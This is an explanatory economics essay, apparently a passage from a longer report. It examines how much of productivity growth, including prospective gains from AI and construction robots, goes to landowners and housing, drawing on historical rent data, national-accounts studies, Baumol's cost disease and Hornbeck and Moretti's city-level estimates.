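Landowners kept nearly the same share of farm income while agriculture shrank relative to the rest of the economy. According to the Cambridge chapter, agriculture's share of national income fell from about 20% in 1851 to 6% in the first decade of the twentieth century. Rent fell from 7% to 2% of national income over the same period, so it went from about 35% of farm income to about 33%.

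Farming shrank partly because people spend a smaller fraction of their income on food as they get richer. Suppose a family earns £50 and spends £30 of it on food. If its income doubles and it raises its food spending to £42, food falls from 60% of the budget to 42%, and incomes that depend on food grow more slowly than other incomes.

Imports were also a major reason British land rents fell. Parliament repealed the Corn Laws, which had taxed imported grain, in 1846, and railways and steamships later brought cheap grain from the American prairies. In Ricardo's theory, rents fall when a country can stop farming its worst land. Real rents per acre in Britain rose slowly until the 1870s, levelled off, and then slumped.

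Farmers also learned to get more from their land with inputs bought from other industries. In 1841, every 100 farm workers generated work for 27 people off the farm, and by 1911 they generated work for 67. The shortage of land slowed growth in the economy as a whole by a fairly small amount. Allen estimates that having less land per worker took 0.19 percentage points off the annual growth of output per worker between 1830 and 1860, while technical progress added 0.94.

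Land's share fell while machines and know-how multiplied, but this is consistent with σ, the elasticity of substitution between land and everything else, being well below 1. The share rule depends on *effective* land, and Britain gained a lot of it, because a prairie that steamships could reach worked like extra acres in Norfolk. The record therefore offers little reassurance about an economy that has already used the world's good sites and has no new land to open.

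The people who received farm rent were also a narrow group. Allen (2017) estimates in *Class Structure and Inequality during the Industrial Revolution* that farmers who owned their land received 35% of the rent in 1688 and 28% in 1798, and assumes 20% after that. Most of the rest went to the aristocracy, the gentry, Church of England clergy and university teachers, whose colleges relied on income from their estates.

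Economists lost interest in landlords as rents shrank. Naidu's *A Political Economy Take on W/Y* quotes the economist Joan Robinson, who wrote that by the time of Marx and Marshall "landlords were not any longer the question". Since the Second World War, housing has made landlords relevant again.

### House prices since 1870

Knoll, Schularick and Steger, in *No Price Like Home*, collected house prices for 14 rich countries from more than 60 sources, some reaching back to 1870. Inflation-adjusted house prices in most of these countries were not much higher in the 1960s than just before the First World War, although people had become a good deal richer. Prices then rose sharply, and the average real price was 3.3 times as high in 2012 as in 1950.

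Knoll and colleagues separate the price of land from the cost of building by assuming that house prices follow a simple formula:

```
house price growth = (land price growth)^α × (construction cost growth)^(1 − α)
```

Here growth means the later price divided by the earlier one, and α is land's share of the value of housing, which Knoll and colleagues set at one half. Between 1950 and 2012, house prices rose 3.3-fold and construction costs 1.5-fold, which implies that land prices rose about 7.5-fold and account for 84% of the increase in house prices. That share would be 76% if α were a quarter and 92% if it were three quarters. Knoll and colleagues mostly inferred land prices from house prices and construction costs, but in the four countries where they found independent records of residential land prices, the inferred and recorded prices moved closely together.

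Knoll and colleagues read the postwar rise in land and house prices as belated support for Ricardo, but it supports the national version of the claim less than it seems to. Real house prices grew by about 2% a year after the war, while income per person in most of these countries grew by 2% to 3%. A standard house therefore cost no more relative to average income in 2012 than it had around 1950, though house prices grew faster than incomes in the last decades of the twentieth century. Land prices grew faster than house prices, at about 3.3% a year, but total income also grew faster than income per person because populations rose.

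Farmland prices can be a poor guide to farm rent's share of income. The real price of farmland more than doubled between 1900 and 2012 in the 11 countries with data. In Britain, one of the 11, farm rent almost vanished as a share of income over the same century.

### Housing and the capital share

National accounts measure the income itself. In *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share*, Rognlie (2015) responded to Thomas Piketty's argument that capital's share of income was rising because the rich kept accumulating more capital. Rognlie used net shares, which leave out the income that only makes up for wear on buildings and machines.

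Across the G7, a group of seven large rich economies, housing income rose from about 3% of net private income in 1950 to nearly 10% in 2010. Income from all other capital fell from about 23% to 20%, dropping steeply in the 1970s and then partly recovering. All of the increase in capital's net share over the period therefore came from housing.

| Country | Housing's share of net private income, earliest decade with data | 2000s |
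|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.3% (1950s) | 8.2% |
| France | 3.6% (1950s) | 10.8% |
| United Kingdom | 1.2% (1950s) | 7.3% |
| Canada (owner-occupied homes only) | 6.6% (1960s) | 8.6% |
| Japan (owner-occupied homes only) | 4.2% (1960s) | 7.0% |
| Italy | 4.3% (1990s) | 6.4% |
| Germany | 2.9% (1990s) | 3.4% |

Some of this rise may come from how housing income is measured. The accounts treat everything homeowners earn from their homes as capital income, though part of it pays for their own work on the house. Official estimates of imputed rent may also follow controlled rents. Britain controlled many rents after the war, which may partly explain why its figure was only 1.2%. If so, the later rise partly reflects the end of controls. Rognlie acknowledges both problems but doubts that they can explain a threefold increase, since homeownership did not rise nearly enough.

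Germán Gutiérrez and Sophie Piton (2020) studied the part of the economy that Rognlie found flat and noticed that statistical agencies outside the United States count some housing as part of the corporate sector. After removing that housing, they found that labour's share had fallen in the United States but had barely moved in most other large rich economies. The apparent worldwide fall in labour's share therefore partly reflected how housing was counted, but the American fall needs another explanation.

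According to *Most of the modern rise in the capital share is land*, a review of this research on a Georgist website, Simcha Barkai finds that in American non-financial corporations since the 1980s, both labour's share and the share needed to pay for capital fell. Pure profit, which is what remains after both, rose to make up the difference, and Barkai attributes this to market power. Rognlie's own breakdown supports this view, since changes in firms' markups over cost explain most of the rises and falls in capital's share outside housing. Owners of firms with market power are therefore serious rivals to landowners for income, even in the data best known for showing the importance of housing.

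The Georgist review describes the modern rise in capital's share as overwhelmingly a rise in land values. The American figures roughly support that, but a rise in a small share is small compared with the growth of the whole economy.

### How much of American growth went to housing

According to decade averages that Rognlie took from the national accounts, housing received 7.2% of American net private income in the 1980s and 8.2% in the 2000s, while real income roughly doubled. If income rose from $100 to $200, housing's share rose from $7.20 to $16.40, so housing received about $9.20 of the extra $100.

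Housing income includes the return on buildings as well as land. Land's share of that income can be estimated from its share of housing value, assuming that a dollar's worth of land earns as much as a dollar's worth of building. In the United States, land's share of housing value was 13% in 1950, 27% in 1980, 40% in 1990 and 38% in 2010, according to figures compiled by Knoll and colleagues.

| | 1950s to 2000s | 1980s to 2000s |
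|---|---|---|
| Growth in real income | about 5-fold | about 2-fold |
| Housing's share of income | 5.3% to 8.2% | 7.2% to 8.2% |
| Land's share of income (estimate) | 0.7% to 3.0% | 2.4% to 3.0% |
| Housing's part of the extra income | 8.9% | 9.2% |
| Land's part of the extra income | 3.6% | 3.7% |

Land accounts for about four fifths of the increase in housing's share since the 1950s, as one would expect from the Georgist review, but land still received less than 4 cents of each extra dollar of income. The absorbed share, which also counts the rising cost of existing buildings, probably lies between the bottom two rows. The result hardly depends on the growth figure used. In dollars unadjusted for inflation, income roughly tripled between the 1980s and the 2000s, and housing's share of the increase was 8.7%.

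The land estimate may be a little high. People who expect a plot to gain value will accept a lower rent today, so a dollar of land usually yields less current income than a dollar of building. On the other hand, national income excludes capital gains. Someone who owned land in Palo Alto in 1950 became rich mainly through the rising price, which the table leaves out. Much of that gain is the present value of rents that later years' accounts will include, so adding it to rent would count some of the same income twice.

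The figure is higher for France, where housing's share rose most in percentage points. The French economy grew roughly fivefold between the 1950s and the 2000s, so about an eighth of the extra income went to housing.

Rognlie's series ends in 2010. The American economy has since grown to about one and a half times its average size in the 2000s. If housing had taken half of that growth, its share of income as Rognlie measures it would now be about 22%. That can't have happened, because all American rents, paid and imputed, come to about a tenth of GDP before subtracting any costs, or perhaps 16% of Rognlie's narrower income measure.

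Followers of George object that official statistics understate rent. Batt reports the economist Michael Hudson's complaint that the American accounts rely on tax returns from commercial property, ignore the imputed rent of homeowners, and deduct so much depreciation that land income almost disappears. That may be a fair criticism of the narrow line for rental income in some textbooks, but it applies much less to Rognlie's figures, where imputed rent makes up most of housing income. Batt estimates that all land and resource rents make up about a third of the economy. But even if the accounts missed two thirds of the income from residential land, that land would account for 11 cents of each dollar of recent growth.

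The table omits land under offices, shops, farms and mines. The 5% of world income that Trammell and Patel cite for natural resources comes from Maya Eden and Kevin Kuruc (2024) and excludes urban land, where most of the postwar increase happened. Adding the 3% for American residential land gives about 8%. This sum mixes a world figure with a national one and still omits commercial sites, but it is a better starting point for the share rule than 5%. At σ = 0.5, land starting from 8% would take half of income after the other inputs had grown 11.5-fold, compared with 19-fold if it started from 5%.

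### Who receives housing income

Rognlie notes that in countries where most people own their homes, most of the housing sector's output is imputed rent, the rent that owner-occupiers in effect pay themselves. *Housing Prices, Mortgage Interest Rates and the Rising Share of Capital Income* (La Cava 2016) splits the American figures by region and type of housing to find where the increase came from. According to the Georgist review, nearly all of it was imputed rent, and it was concentrated in states where building is difficult.

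The recipients are therefore very different from Ricardo's landlords. In Britain around 1800, a few thousand families, the church and the universities collected most of the rent. About two thirds of American households now own a home, and a homeowner whose imputed rent goes up gets no cash. The gain becomes spendable only if the owner borrows against the house, moves somewhere cheaper, or leaves the house to someone. Some of the measured income also goes to mortgage lenders, because the accounts measure what a house earns before interest.

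Tenants get none of this gain. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The national figure of 9 cents does not describe their situation. A tenant who spends 40% of income on rent could easily lose a large part of a raise to the landlord.

Still, income from homes reaches many more people than income from firms. Trammell and Patel put the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 to 1, at 0.75 for all American wealth and over 0.9 for public shares. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares.

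### What income shares can't show about causes

Landowners' share of income can rise for reasons that have nothing to do with productivity. American productivity grew very quickly in the 1950s and 1960s, but housing's share of income rose only from 5.3% in the 1950s to 5.7% in the 1970s. Most of the increase came later, when productivity was growing more slowly, which is the opposite of what we would expect if productivity growth were the main driver. Before 1914, house prices stayed flat in most of the countries that Knoll and colleagues studied, even though incomes rose.

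House prices don't reliably track housing income. Japan was the only one of the 14 countries where house prices fell significantly over the two decades before 2012, yet owner-occupied housing's share of Japanese income rose from 4.1% in the 1980s to 7.0% in the 2000s. In other countries, interest rates may explain part of the gap between prices and income. When rates fall, buyers pay more for the same stream of rent, so prices can rise without any change in what landowners receive. In Rognlie's model, a fall in rates caused by higher saving lowers housing's share of income, because cheaper finance leads to more building, which lowers rents.

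A share of income also can't show what would have happened otherwise. If expensive housing keeps people out of a city where they would have been more productive, the country's total income is lower, but the loss doesn't show up in how the remaining income is divided. Land can therefore do a lot of damage even when its share is low, as the fixed input does to wages in the Korinek and Suh simulation.

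The largest reservation about this record is that new machines mostly made workers more valuable between 1840 and 2000, and rising wages absorbed much of the gain. The record is therefore much better evidence against the national version of the claim than against the long-run version.

Rognlie's own explanation is that housing has become scarcer because land is scarcer and building is more expensive. Both reduce the amount of housing, but rents per home rise by more than enough to offset that, because people don't cut back much when housing gets more expensive. DeLong (2015), in *Discussion of Matthew Rognlie*, praised Rognlie for not claiming to have settled how to interpret the numbers. That caution seems right, because higher building costs and higher land prices both appear in the accounts as more housing income, but only higher land prices are a gain to the owners of a fixed factor.

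## Why housing grows dearer as other goods grow cheaper

Building a home can become more expensive even when nothing about land has changed. In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol explained why building and similar work gets steadily more expensive while factory goods get cheaper. His model doesn't include land, and the extra money from the rising prices it explains goes to workers. Even so, people now often cite the Baumol effect as a reason to expect housing to absorb the gains from AI.

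### Baumol's two sectors

*Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol, 1967) divides the economy into two sectors. In the slow sector, output per hour of work stays constant. For example, a half-hour horn quintet requires two and a half hours of labour from its five players, and playing it faster would make the performance worse. In the fast sector, such as manufacturing, output per hour grows at a constant rate, r. Labour is the only cost. Because workers can change jobs, the hourly wage is the same in both sectors, and it rises as fast as productivity in the fast sector.

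If a and b are the starting outputs per hour in the slow and fast sectors, W is the starting wage and t is the number of years, then:

```
cost of one slow-sector unit = W × e^(rt) / a
cost of one fast-sector unit = W × e^(rt) / (b × e^(rt)) = W / b
slow cost / fast cost        = (b / a) × e^(rt)
```

The relative price of the slow good rises at rate r, the gap between the two productivity growth rates, and never stops rising.

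Suppose a haircut takes an hour, a factory worker makes four lamps an hour, and everyone earns $20 an hour. A haircut costs $20 and a lamp $5. If the factory's output per worker grows 2% a year, after 35 years a worker there makes eight lamps an hour and earns $40. A lamp still costs $5, but a haircut now costs $40. The barber works no faster but earns twice as much, because a barbershop that still paid $20 would lose its staff to the lamp factory.

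Nobody in this example is worse off, because an hour's work still buys one haircut and now buys eight lamps instead of four. So if a home of the same quality takes more hours of work to buy than it used to, the Baumol effect can't be the whole reason. Either builders have become less efficient or something other than labour, such as land, has become more expensive.

As with land, the share of income people spend on haircuts grows if they cut back proportionally less than the price rises. It can also grow if their demand for haircuts rises faster than their income. Baumol thought higher education fit this pattern because families kept paying the higher fees. Theatres, by contrast, were losing their audiences. His extreme example of a vanishing product was a kind of housing, the large stately home, which had become so expensive to run that even wealthy buyers were losing interest.

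If people keep consuming the two sectors' outputs in fixed proportion, workers have to keep moving into the slow sector. Under Baumol's formula, the economy's growth rate is then r, the fast sector's productivity growth rate, multiplied by the fraction of workers still in that sector. If r is 2%, the economy grows 1% when half the workers are in the fast sector and 0.5% when a quarter are.

William Nordhaus tested these predictions in *Baumol's Diseases* (2008), using data on American industries from 1948 to 2001. Industries with slow productivity growth saw their relative prices rise and their real output fall relative to other industries. Differences in productivity growth passed into prices almost one for one, so customers got most of the benefit of faster progress. The shift towards slow industries reduced annual productivity growth by roughly half a percentage point. If AI companies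 pass on their gains in the same way, most of those gains will reach households as cheaper goods and services, and the effect on land will depend on what households do with the savings.

### Barbers and landowners

Haircuts become more expensive because barbers could earn more in other jobs, so their pay has to rise to keep them cutting hair. Land in a good location stays there whatever people pay for it. When manufactured goods get cheaper and people use the savings to bid more for that land, the whole increase is economic rent. Price statistics don't distinguish this increase from the one for haircuts.

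A new home requires both labor and land. Plumbers' and roofers' pay rises with everyone else's (the Baumol effect), and the price of the plot depends on how many people want to live there and how many homes the area can hold.

If higher wages make new homes more expensive to build, buyers will also pay more for existing ones. The owner of a house built in 1980 then gains from the rise in builders' pay. This gain isn't land rent, but it counts towards the share of AI productivity gains absorbed by land and housing. It is partly temporary, because repairs cost more and the building eventually needs replacing at the new cost.

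In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones apply Baumol's reasoning to AI. They treat GDP as the combined output of many tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, so doing far more of one task can't make up for a shortage of another. They call this a "weak link" economy because the tasks that are hardest to improve hold back GDP.

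If that elasticity is 0.5, their equation for the split of income becomes:

```
machine owners' income / workers' income
    = (automated tasks / human tasks)² / (machines / workers)
```

Automating more tasks raises machine owners' share of income, but adding more machines lowers it, because the automated goods become so cheap that people spend less on them in total. With half of all tasks automated and two machines per worker, machine owners get a third of income. They also get a third with 90% of tasks automated and 162 machines per worker, or with 99% automated and about 19,600 machines per worker.

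In the chapter's main example, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Workers end up with about two thirds of income, even though the tasks left to them shrink towards zero. That result requires automation and investment to keep pace with each other, and Aghion and colleagues say that economists don't know enough about automation to predict whether they will. Korinek and Suh, using a different model with a fixed input, found that automation outpaced investment and wages fell.

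Workers do well in the chapter's example because they are the only weak link. The chapter doesn't include land, but if production also needed sites that nothing could replace, landowners would presumably have a similar claim on income. Their position would be safer than the workers', who have to find another task when machines take over theirs. Machines can't replace a site in central London, though they can help people use fewer sites.

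### What people would buy with the savings

In Song's model, rent rises only if total spending on automated goods falls. In practice, even then, people could spend the savings on other scarce things instead of housing.

Evidence suggests that housing's share of household budgets changes slowly. Morris Davis and François Ortalo-Magné, in *Household Expenditures, Wages, Rents* (2011), found that the typical American renter spent about 24% of income on housing in 1980, 1990 and 2000, with little difference between cities. David Albouy and colleagues, in *Housing Demand, Cost-of-Living Inequality, and the Affordability Crisis* (2016), found that demand for housing rises proportionally less than income, which alone would shrink housing's share as people get richer. But they also found that people don't cut back much when housing gets more expensive, so rising prices push the share up.

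The Baumol effect alone can therefore raise housing's share of budgets a little. With the same illustrative numbers as before (a budget share of 30%, an income elasticity of 0.8 and a price elasticity of 0.6), suppose housing is made entirely by workers whose productivity never improves. When incomes double, the relative price of housing doubles too, and its budget share rises to about 34%. All of that increase pays for building work or existing buildings, not land rent. If productivity in building rose as fast as in everything else, the relative price wouldn't change and the share would fall to about 26%.

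In an essay for Forethought, Philip Trammell considers whether people would spend their extra income on human work instead. Suppose machine-made goods can give a person at most 10 units of satisfaction, and human-made goods, such as live music, at most 1. People could then live very well without human-made goods. But as machine-made goods multiply, one more of them is eventually worth almost nothing, and nearly all spending shifts to human-made goods.

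Human work is also a luxury in this example. With five units of machine-made goods and one unit of human-made goods per person, someone with less than 38% of the average budget buys nothing human-made, while a very rich person spends about five sixths of each additional dollar on human-made goods. The essay cites Joachim Hubmer (2023), who finds in American data that richer people also spend a larger fraction of their budgets on labour-intensive goods.

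Yet labour's share of American income fell over the period Hubmer studied. Hubmer argues that people kept inventing new uses for capital, and that this outweighed the growing taste for labour. Trammell expects the same to happen with AI and concludes that the taste for human work will probably slow the fall in labour's share without reversing it.

Trammell's reasons for doubting that labour will stay valuable apply partly to land. Many other things will be scarce too, including natural beaches, historical artefacts, patented products and cleared flight paths for private jets. People may also spend heavily to outdo rivals in lawsuits, marketing and military power. Any of these could come to dominate spending, but all are far from it now. Mining is 1.2% of American GDP, and arts, entertainment and recreation together are 1.1%. Roughly 3% of net private income went to land under American homes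 in the 2000s, a larger share than either.

People also invent substitutes for whatever is scarce. Trammell points out that Coca-Cola Original had over half of American soda sales in 1940 and has under a fifth now, mostly because many more drinks became available. Trammell also cites farming, where new methods needed less and less land. This precedent applies better to farmland than to city land. Taller buildings, faster trains and remote work all substitute for a central location, but none has yet made people indifferent to where they live.

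Trammell lists room around the house among the limits on how much people can enjoy, because each new piece of furniture gets in the way of the others. If AI makes objects nearly free, a larger home may be one of the few purchases that makes the others more enjoyable, so people may spend more on housing. How much of that extra spending goes to landowners depends on whether builders can add rooms cheaply.

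### Why building stopped improving

By Baumol's test, construction should be a sector where productivity grows quickly. Baumol contrasted teaching, where the labour is the product, with making air conditioners, whose buyers neither know nor care how much labour went into them. The same is true of most people who buy houses.

Construction has had some of the worst productivity growth in the American economy. *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2022) reports that value added per construction worker was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970. From 1950 to 2020, output per worker in manufacturing rose more than ninefold. Construction has lagged in other countries too. In 29 countries with data for 1996 to 2019, construction productivity grew by an average of 0.4% a year, compared with 1.6% for their economies as a whole.

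The price data fit Baumol's model well. Since 1970, American construction prices have risen 5.47% a year, compared with 3.37% for prices across the whole economy. Over 50 years, that gap makes construction about 2.7 times as expensive relative to everything else. Pay per worker in construction grew almost exactly as fast as pay elsewhere, as Baumol assumed. Materials prices and profit margins explain very little of the gap in prices.

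However, the fit is partly a result of how productivity is measured. Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index, so an index that rises too fast makes productivity look worse by the same amount. Goolsbee and Syverson therefore also counted houses. Builders of single-family homes completed 2.63 homes per employee each year in the early 1990s and 2.35 in the late 2010s. Homes got bigger, but even floor area built per employee grew only about 0.5% a year, a quarter of the rate for the whole economy. *Five Decades of Decline*, from the Richmond Fed, summarises research in which Daniel Garcia and Raven Molloy estimate that unmeasured improvements in quality hide at most half a percentage point of growth a year. On that estimate, construction productivity has been roughly flat since 1970. It would then match the slow sector in Baumol's model, in which homes never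 take less work to build.

Homebuilding productivity once grew quickly. *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?* (D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues, 2023) extends the record of homes built per construction worker back to 1900. The number was flat until the mid-1930s, rose steeply until about 1970 and then fell. During the rise, it often grew faster than the number of cars built per car worker. Developers in that period built thousands of homes on single sites of more than 5,000 acres.

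D'Amico and colleagues argue that land-use rules ended the boom. Large projects are harder to get approved than small ones, so developers propose smaller projects. This keeps companies small, because a manager can supervise two sites of a hundred homes more easily than a hundred sites of two homes. Small companies invest less in new technology because they have fewer homes over which to spread its cost. Two fifths of workers building new single-family homes are in firms with fewer than five employees, compared with 2% in manufacturing. Firms with at least 500 employees build four times as many homes per worker as those with fewer than 20.

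The paper estimates that American homebuilders would be about 60% more productive if they were as large as manufacturers, assuming that size causes half of the observed difference in productivity. That share is a guess, because more productive builders may grow larger. Comparisons between places give a smaller effect. Moving from Atlanta's level of regulation to San Francisco's is associated with a fall of just over 5% in revenue per construction worker, although revenue overstates productivity where buildings sell for more.

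After inflation, new American homes cost about twice as much as in 1960, while cars cost 60% less. Construction costs seem to explain only part of the rise in home prices. D'Amico and colleagues report that the real cost of building a simple 1,800-square-foot house rose only 18% between 1985 and 2021. The construction price index suggests a much larger increase, perhaps because it covers every kind of construction and leaves out materials. Building costs also explain only a small fraction of the differences in home prices between places, so most of those differences probably come from land and limits on its use. By the Knoll estimate, land accounts for about four fifths of the postwar rise in house prices.

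### Robots on building sites

AI and robots could end the stagnation in construction productivity, but so far they have changed office work more than site work. *AI's Impact on Residential Construction Is Smaller Than You Might Think* (2026), from the US National Association of Home Builders, reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics rates 45 of 47 construction occupations as having low or moderate exposure to AI. The other two, construction managers and building inspectors, spend much of their time on planning and paperwork.

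Investment in physical machines is growing. In August, SoftBank backed a $200 million funding round for Gravis Robotics (Thibault, *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites*, 2026). In October, D.R. Horton, the largest American homebuilder by volume, became the first American customer of Promise Robotics, a Toronto company (Scott, *Promise Robotics strikes deal to supply largest US homebuilder DR Horton*, 2026). The agreement covers at least 1,250 homes (Evertiq, *Promise signs deal with D.R. Horton to expand Physical AI production*, 2026). D.R. Horton sells tens of thousands of homes a year, so the deal is a trial. In Salida, Colorado, robots are helping to print a development of 106 homes, which Quirke counts among the largest of its kind (*Robots build one of world's largest printed neighbourhoods*, 2026).

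These projects are too small to show how robots will affect the average cost of a home, but they have already prompted an argument about who would benefit. In *Faster Permits and Robot Factories Help*, the developer Daniel Kaufman (2026) welcomed the D.R. Horton deal and grants to speed up permits in 30 cities, but expected neither to lower the price of a first home. He wrote that most of the deals his firm considers fail for lack of buildable land at a price the finished home can support. A developer has an interest in cheaper land, but a simple example shows how land prices could keep homes from getting cheaper.

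### If building costs halved

Suppose a new home sells for $500,000. The structure costs $300,000 to build, including the builder's normal profit, and the plot costs $200,000. Robots then halve the cost of the structure to $150,000.

If the area has a limited number of plots and each can hold one home, the number of homes doesn't increase. Buyers are as numerous and as rich as before, so they still pay $500,000. A developer can now pay up to $350,000 for a plot, and competition between developers pushes the price up to that level. Landowners get the whole $150,000 saving. The price of the home determines the price of the land, as the price of corn determines rent in Ricardo's argument.

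If developers can get as many plots as they like at $200,000 each, they keep building until home prices fall to $350,000, and buyers get the whole saving.

Most places are somewhere in between. The table holds the price elasticity of demand for homes at 0.6, as in the earlier examples, and varies the supply elasticity of plots.

| Supply elasticity of plots | Price of a plot | Price of a home | Landowners' part of the saving |
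|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $350,000 | $500,000 | 100% |
| 0.5 | $256,000 | $406,000 | 38% |
| 1 | $234,000 | $384,000 | 23% |
| 2 | $219,000 | $369,000 | 13% |
| Unlimited | $200,000 | $350,000 | 0% |

Landowners' share of the gains falls quickly once housing supply responds even slightly. Allowing two homes on a plot works like adding a second plot, so stricter density limits can offset cheaper construction.

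The $150,000 saved previously went to builders, materials and equipment. When robots do the work, builders have to find other jobs, and in the top row the money that paid them goes to whoever owns a vacant plot. Through the Baumol effect, builders receive part of the gains from other industries as wages. Where plots are scarce, automating construction can shift that money to landowners as rent.

Most existing homeowners would not gain from this. In the top row, an ordinary house still sells for $500,000, because the land has risen in value by as much as the structure has fallen. The only owners who gain are those with vacant plots or with buildings so worn out that the next buyer would demolish them. In the bottom row, existing owners lose $150,000 each, which gives them a strong reason to oppose releasing more plots.

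Landowners could gain only a limited amount from cheaper construction. According to Goolsbee and Syverson, the American construction industry's total sales, including roads and offices, averaged about 9% of GDP between 1950 and 2020. If robots halved the cost of everything the industry builds and landowners captured all the savings, they would gain about 4.5% of GDP. To absorb most of the gains from a large AI boom, they would also need people to bid more for sites as incomes rose.

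## Studies that trace a productivity gain through a city

When a city becomes more productive than others, its higher pay attracts newcomers, who compete with residents for homes. Economists usually study this with the Rosen–Roback model, which Sherwin Rosen and Jennifer Roback developed around 1980. People in the model compare cities by pay, housing costs and how pleasant they are to live in. They keep moving until the marginal mover, the person closest to indifferent between two cities, would gain nothing by moving. This state is called spatial equilibrium. In this model, more people don't move to San Francisco for its high salaries because high rents cancel much of the advantage.

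### Two cities

*Estimating Who Benefits from Productivity Growth* (Hornbeck and Moretti, 2019) gives a simple example with two cities. Suppose the cities are the same size, and every worker earns $100 and pays $30 in rent. Productivity rises by 10% in one of them, the boom city. Employers there offer higher pay, and people move in from the other city. Their arrival raises rents in the boom city and slightly limits the rise in wages. The other city loses people, so its rents fall and its employers have to pay slightly more.

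Suppose that 1% more residents raises rents by 1% in either city, and that 1% more workers lowers pay by 0.15%. Suppose also that, once a tenth of the other city's workers have left, the next person would need an extra $1 to leave friends and family. The boom city's workforce then grows by 10%. Its workers earn $108.50 and pay $33 in rent, so they are $5.50 better off. Workers in the other city earn $101.50 and pay $27 in rent, so they are $4.50 better off, even though their own employers are no more productive.

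The table compares this case with some extreme ones. The figures are gains in dollars per worker.

| Case | Boom-city workers | Boom-city landowners | Other city's workers | Other city's landowners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can move and both cities can build | +5.50 | +3 | +4.50 | −3 |
| Nobody can move | +10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The boom city can't build | 0 | +10 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither city can build | +5 | +5 | +5 | −5 |

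If nobody can move, the boom city's workers keep the whole gain, because no newcomers compete with them for jobs or homes. If people can move but the boom city can't add homes, would-be newcomers bid up its rents until living there is no better than living elsewhere. Landowners then get the whole gain, as in the strict form of George's claim.

In the last row, where neither city can build, landowners in the boom city gain $5 and landowners in the other city lose $5. In this model, landowners as a group gain only if building is harder in the boom city than in the places people leave.

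The model assumes that demand for housing depends only on the number of residents, so nobody wants a bigger home after a raise. This omission matters for the national version of the claim. If productivity rose by 10% in both cities in the model, nobody would move, rents wouldn't change, and workers would keep the whole gain. With illustrative numbers, the household formula, which includes the effect of higher incomes, gave landowners and owners of existing homes between 9% and 40% of the gain.

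### Factory cities after 1980

Hornbeck and Moretti used confidential census records of manufacturing plants to measure total factor productivity growth in 193 American metropolitan areas during the 1980s, then tracked jobs, pay and housing costs in those areas until 2010. They measured productivity as the value of what a plant ships relative to its inputs, so a higher price for its products counts as a gain. Productivity rose 5.3% over the decade in the average city, fell 2.2% in a city near the bottom and rose 13.7% in one near the top.

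Simply comparing faster-growing cities with slower ones could mislead. Better schools, for example, might make a city's workers more productive and also attract families who accept lower pay and higher rents to live there. Errors in measuring productivity would also make its effects look smaller than they are. Economists deal with such problems by using an instrument, something that changes productivity but shouldn't affect pay or rents in any other way. Hornbeck and Moretti used four, each of which predicts a city's productivity growth from what it specialised in around 1980:

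- productivity growth in the same industries in other cities
- patenting elsewhere in the technologies that the city's inventors worked on
- export growth in the same industries in other rich countries
- stock market returns for the same industries

House prices in 1980 already reflected any growth that home buyers expected, and this capitalisation would make the measured effect too small. The stock market instrument helps because share prices in 1980 should also have reflected what investors expected, so later returns mostly capture surprises.

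The four instruments highlight different cities. Richmond ranks first on the industry measure, Stamford on patents, Lexington on exports and Greenville on share prices. The results are similar across all four, which makes it less likely that one unusual group of cities drives the findings. But all four depend on the assumption that cities with promising industries in 1980 weren't about to change for some unrelated reason.

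The table gives the percentage effect of a 1% rise in a city's manufacturing TFP in the 1980s.

| Outcome | 1980–1990 | 1980–2000 | 1980–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 2.38 | 4.16 | 4.03 |
| Earnings per worker | 0.91 | 1.45 | 1.46 |
| Rents | 0.98 | 1.47 | 1.09 |

Earnings rose by more than productivity. Hornbeck and Moretti think this can happen when a city's growth makes its firms even more productive. Home values rose 2.46% by 2000, much more than rents, so buyers probably expected rents to keep rising.

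A renter's gain depends on all local prices. Housing is about a third of spending, and a 1% rise in rents also raises the price of other local goods and services, such as haircuts and restaurant meals, by about 0.35%. The total effect is to raise a renter's cost of living by 0.56%. By 2000, renters' pay had risen by 1.45% but their purchasing power by only 0.62%. Higher local prices had offset 57% of the raise, which NBER's *Who Gains When a City Has a Productivity Spurt?* (2018) rounds up to two thirds.

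Landowners did not get all of that 57%, because higher rents took only about 33% of the raise. The rest of the 57% went to other local prices, which rise partly because barbers and cooks in a booming city earn more. Renters also seem to have done better with time. By 2010 rents had eased while pay had held up, and the same calculation gives renters a gain of about 0.85%, or 58% of the raise. Building probably took a long time to catch up with the newcomers.

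People who already owned homes did much better. Owners who stayed for good, and whose heirs stayed too, gained 1.11%. They avoided the higher rents but paid more for other things. Owners who could spend the increase in their home's value, for instance by moving somewhere cheaper, gained 1.60%.

### The cities people left

Workers who moved to cities with growing productivity also affected the cities they left. To estimate this effect, Hornbeck and Moretti calculated how many workers each city's productivity growth attracted, used migration patterns from 1975 to 1980 to assign those workers to home cities, and then worked out how pay and rents would change in each home city.

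Houston's productivity grew by 2.4% in the 1980s. One study estimates that this drew 86,031 workers to the city by 2000, including 4,551 from Dallas. It estimates that annual pay in Houston rose by $1,490 and a renter's housing costs by $501, in 2017 dollars. In the average other city, pay rose by $9 and rent fell by $8. These amounts are tiny, but they add up across 192 other cities, most of which also became more productive.

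The next table adds up the effects for the average renter, in dollars a year by 2000.

| | From growth in the renter's own city | From growth in other cities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings | +3,823 | +931 | +4,754 |
| Housing costs | +1,286 | −1,059 | +227 |
| Other local prices | +900 | −741 | +159 |
| Purchasing power | +1,636 | +2,731 | +4,367 |

Higher housing costs took 34 cents of each extra dollar that renters earned from growth in their own city. The figure falls to about 5 cents when the effects of growth elsewhere are included. The first figure is a fairly good estimate of how much of a local gain housing absorbs, and the second is close to the estimate for land from the national accounts.

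Growth in other cities accounted for nearly two thirds of renters' total gain but about a quarter of homeowners', because homeowners' properties lost value when neighbours moved away. Averaged across the two groups, 38% of workers' gain occurred outside the cities where productivity had risen. Landowners' gains in some places were largely offset by losses in others. Hornbeck said in Chicago Booth's *Who Benefits Most from Productivity Growth?* that "homeowners across the US are not capturing a substantial portion of the gains".

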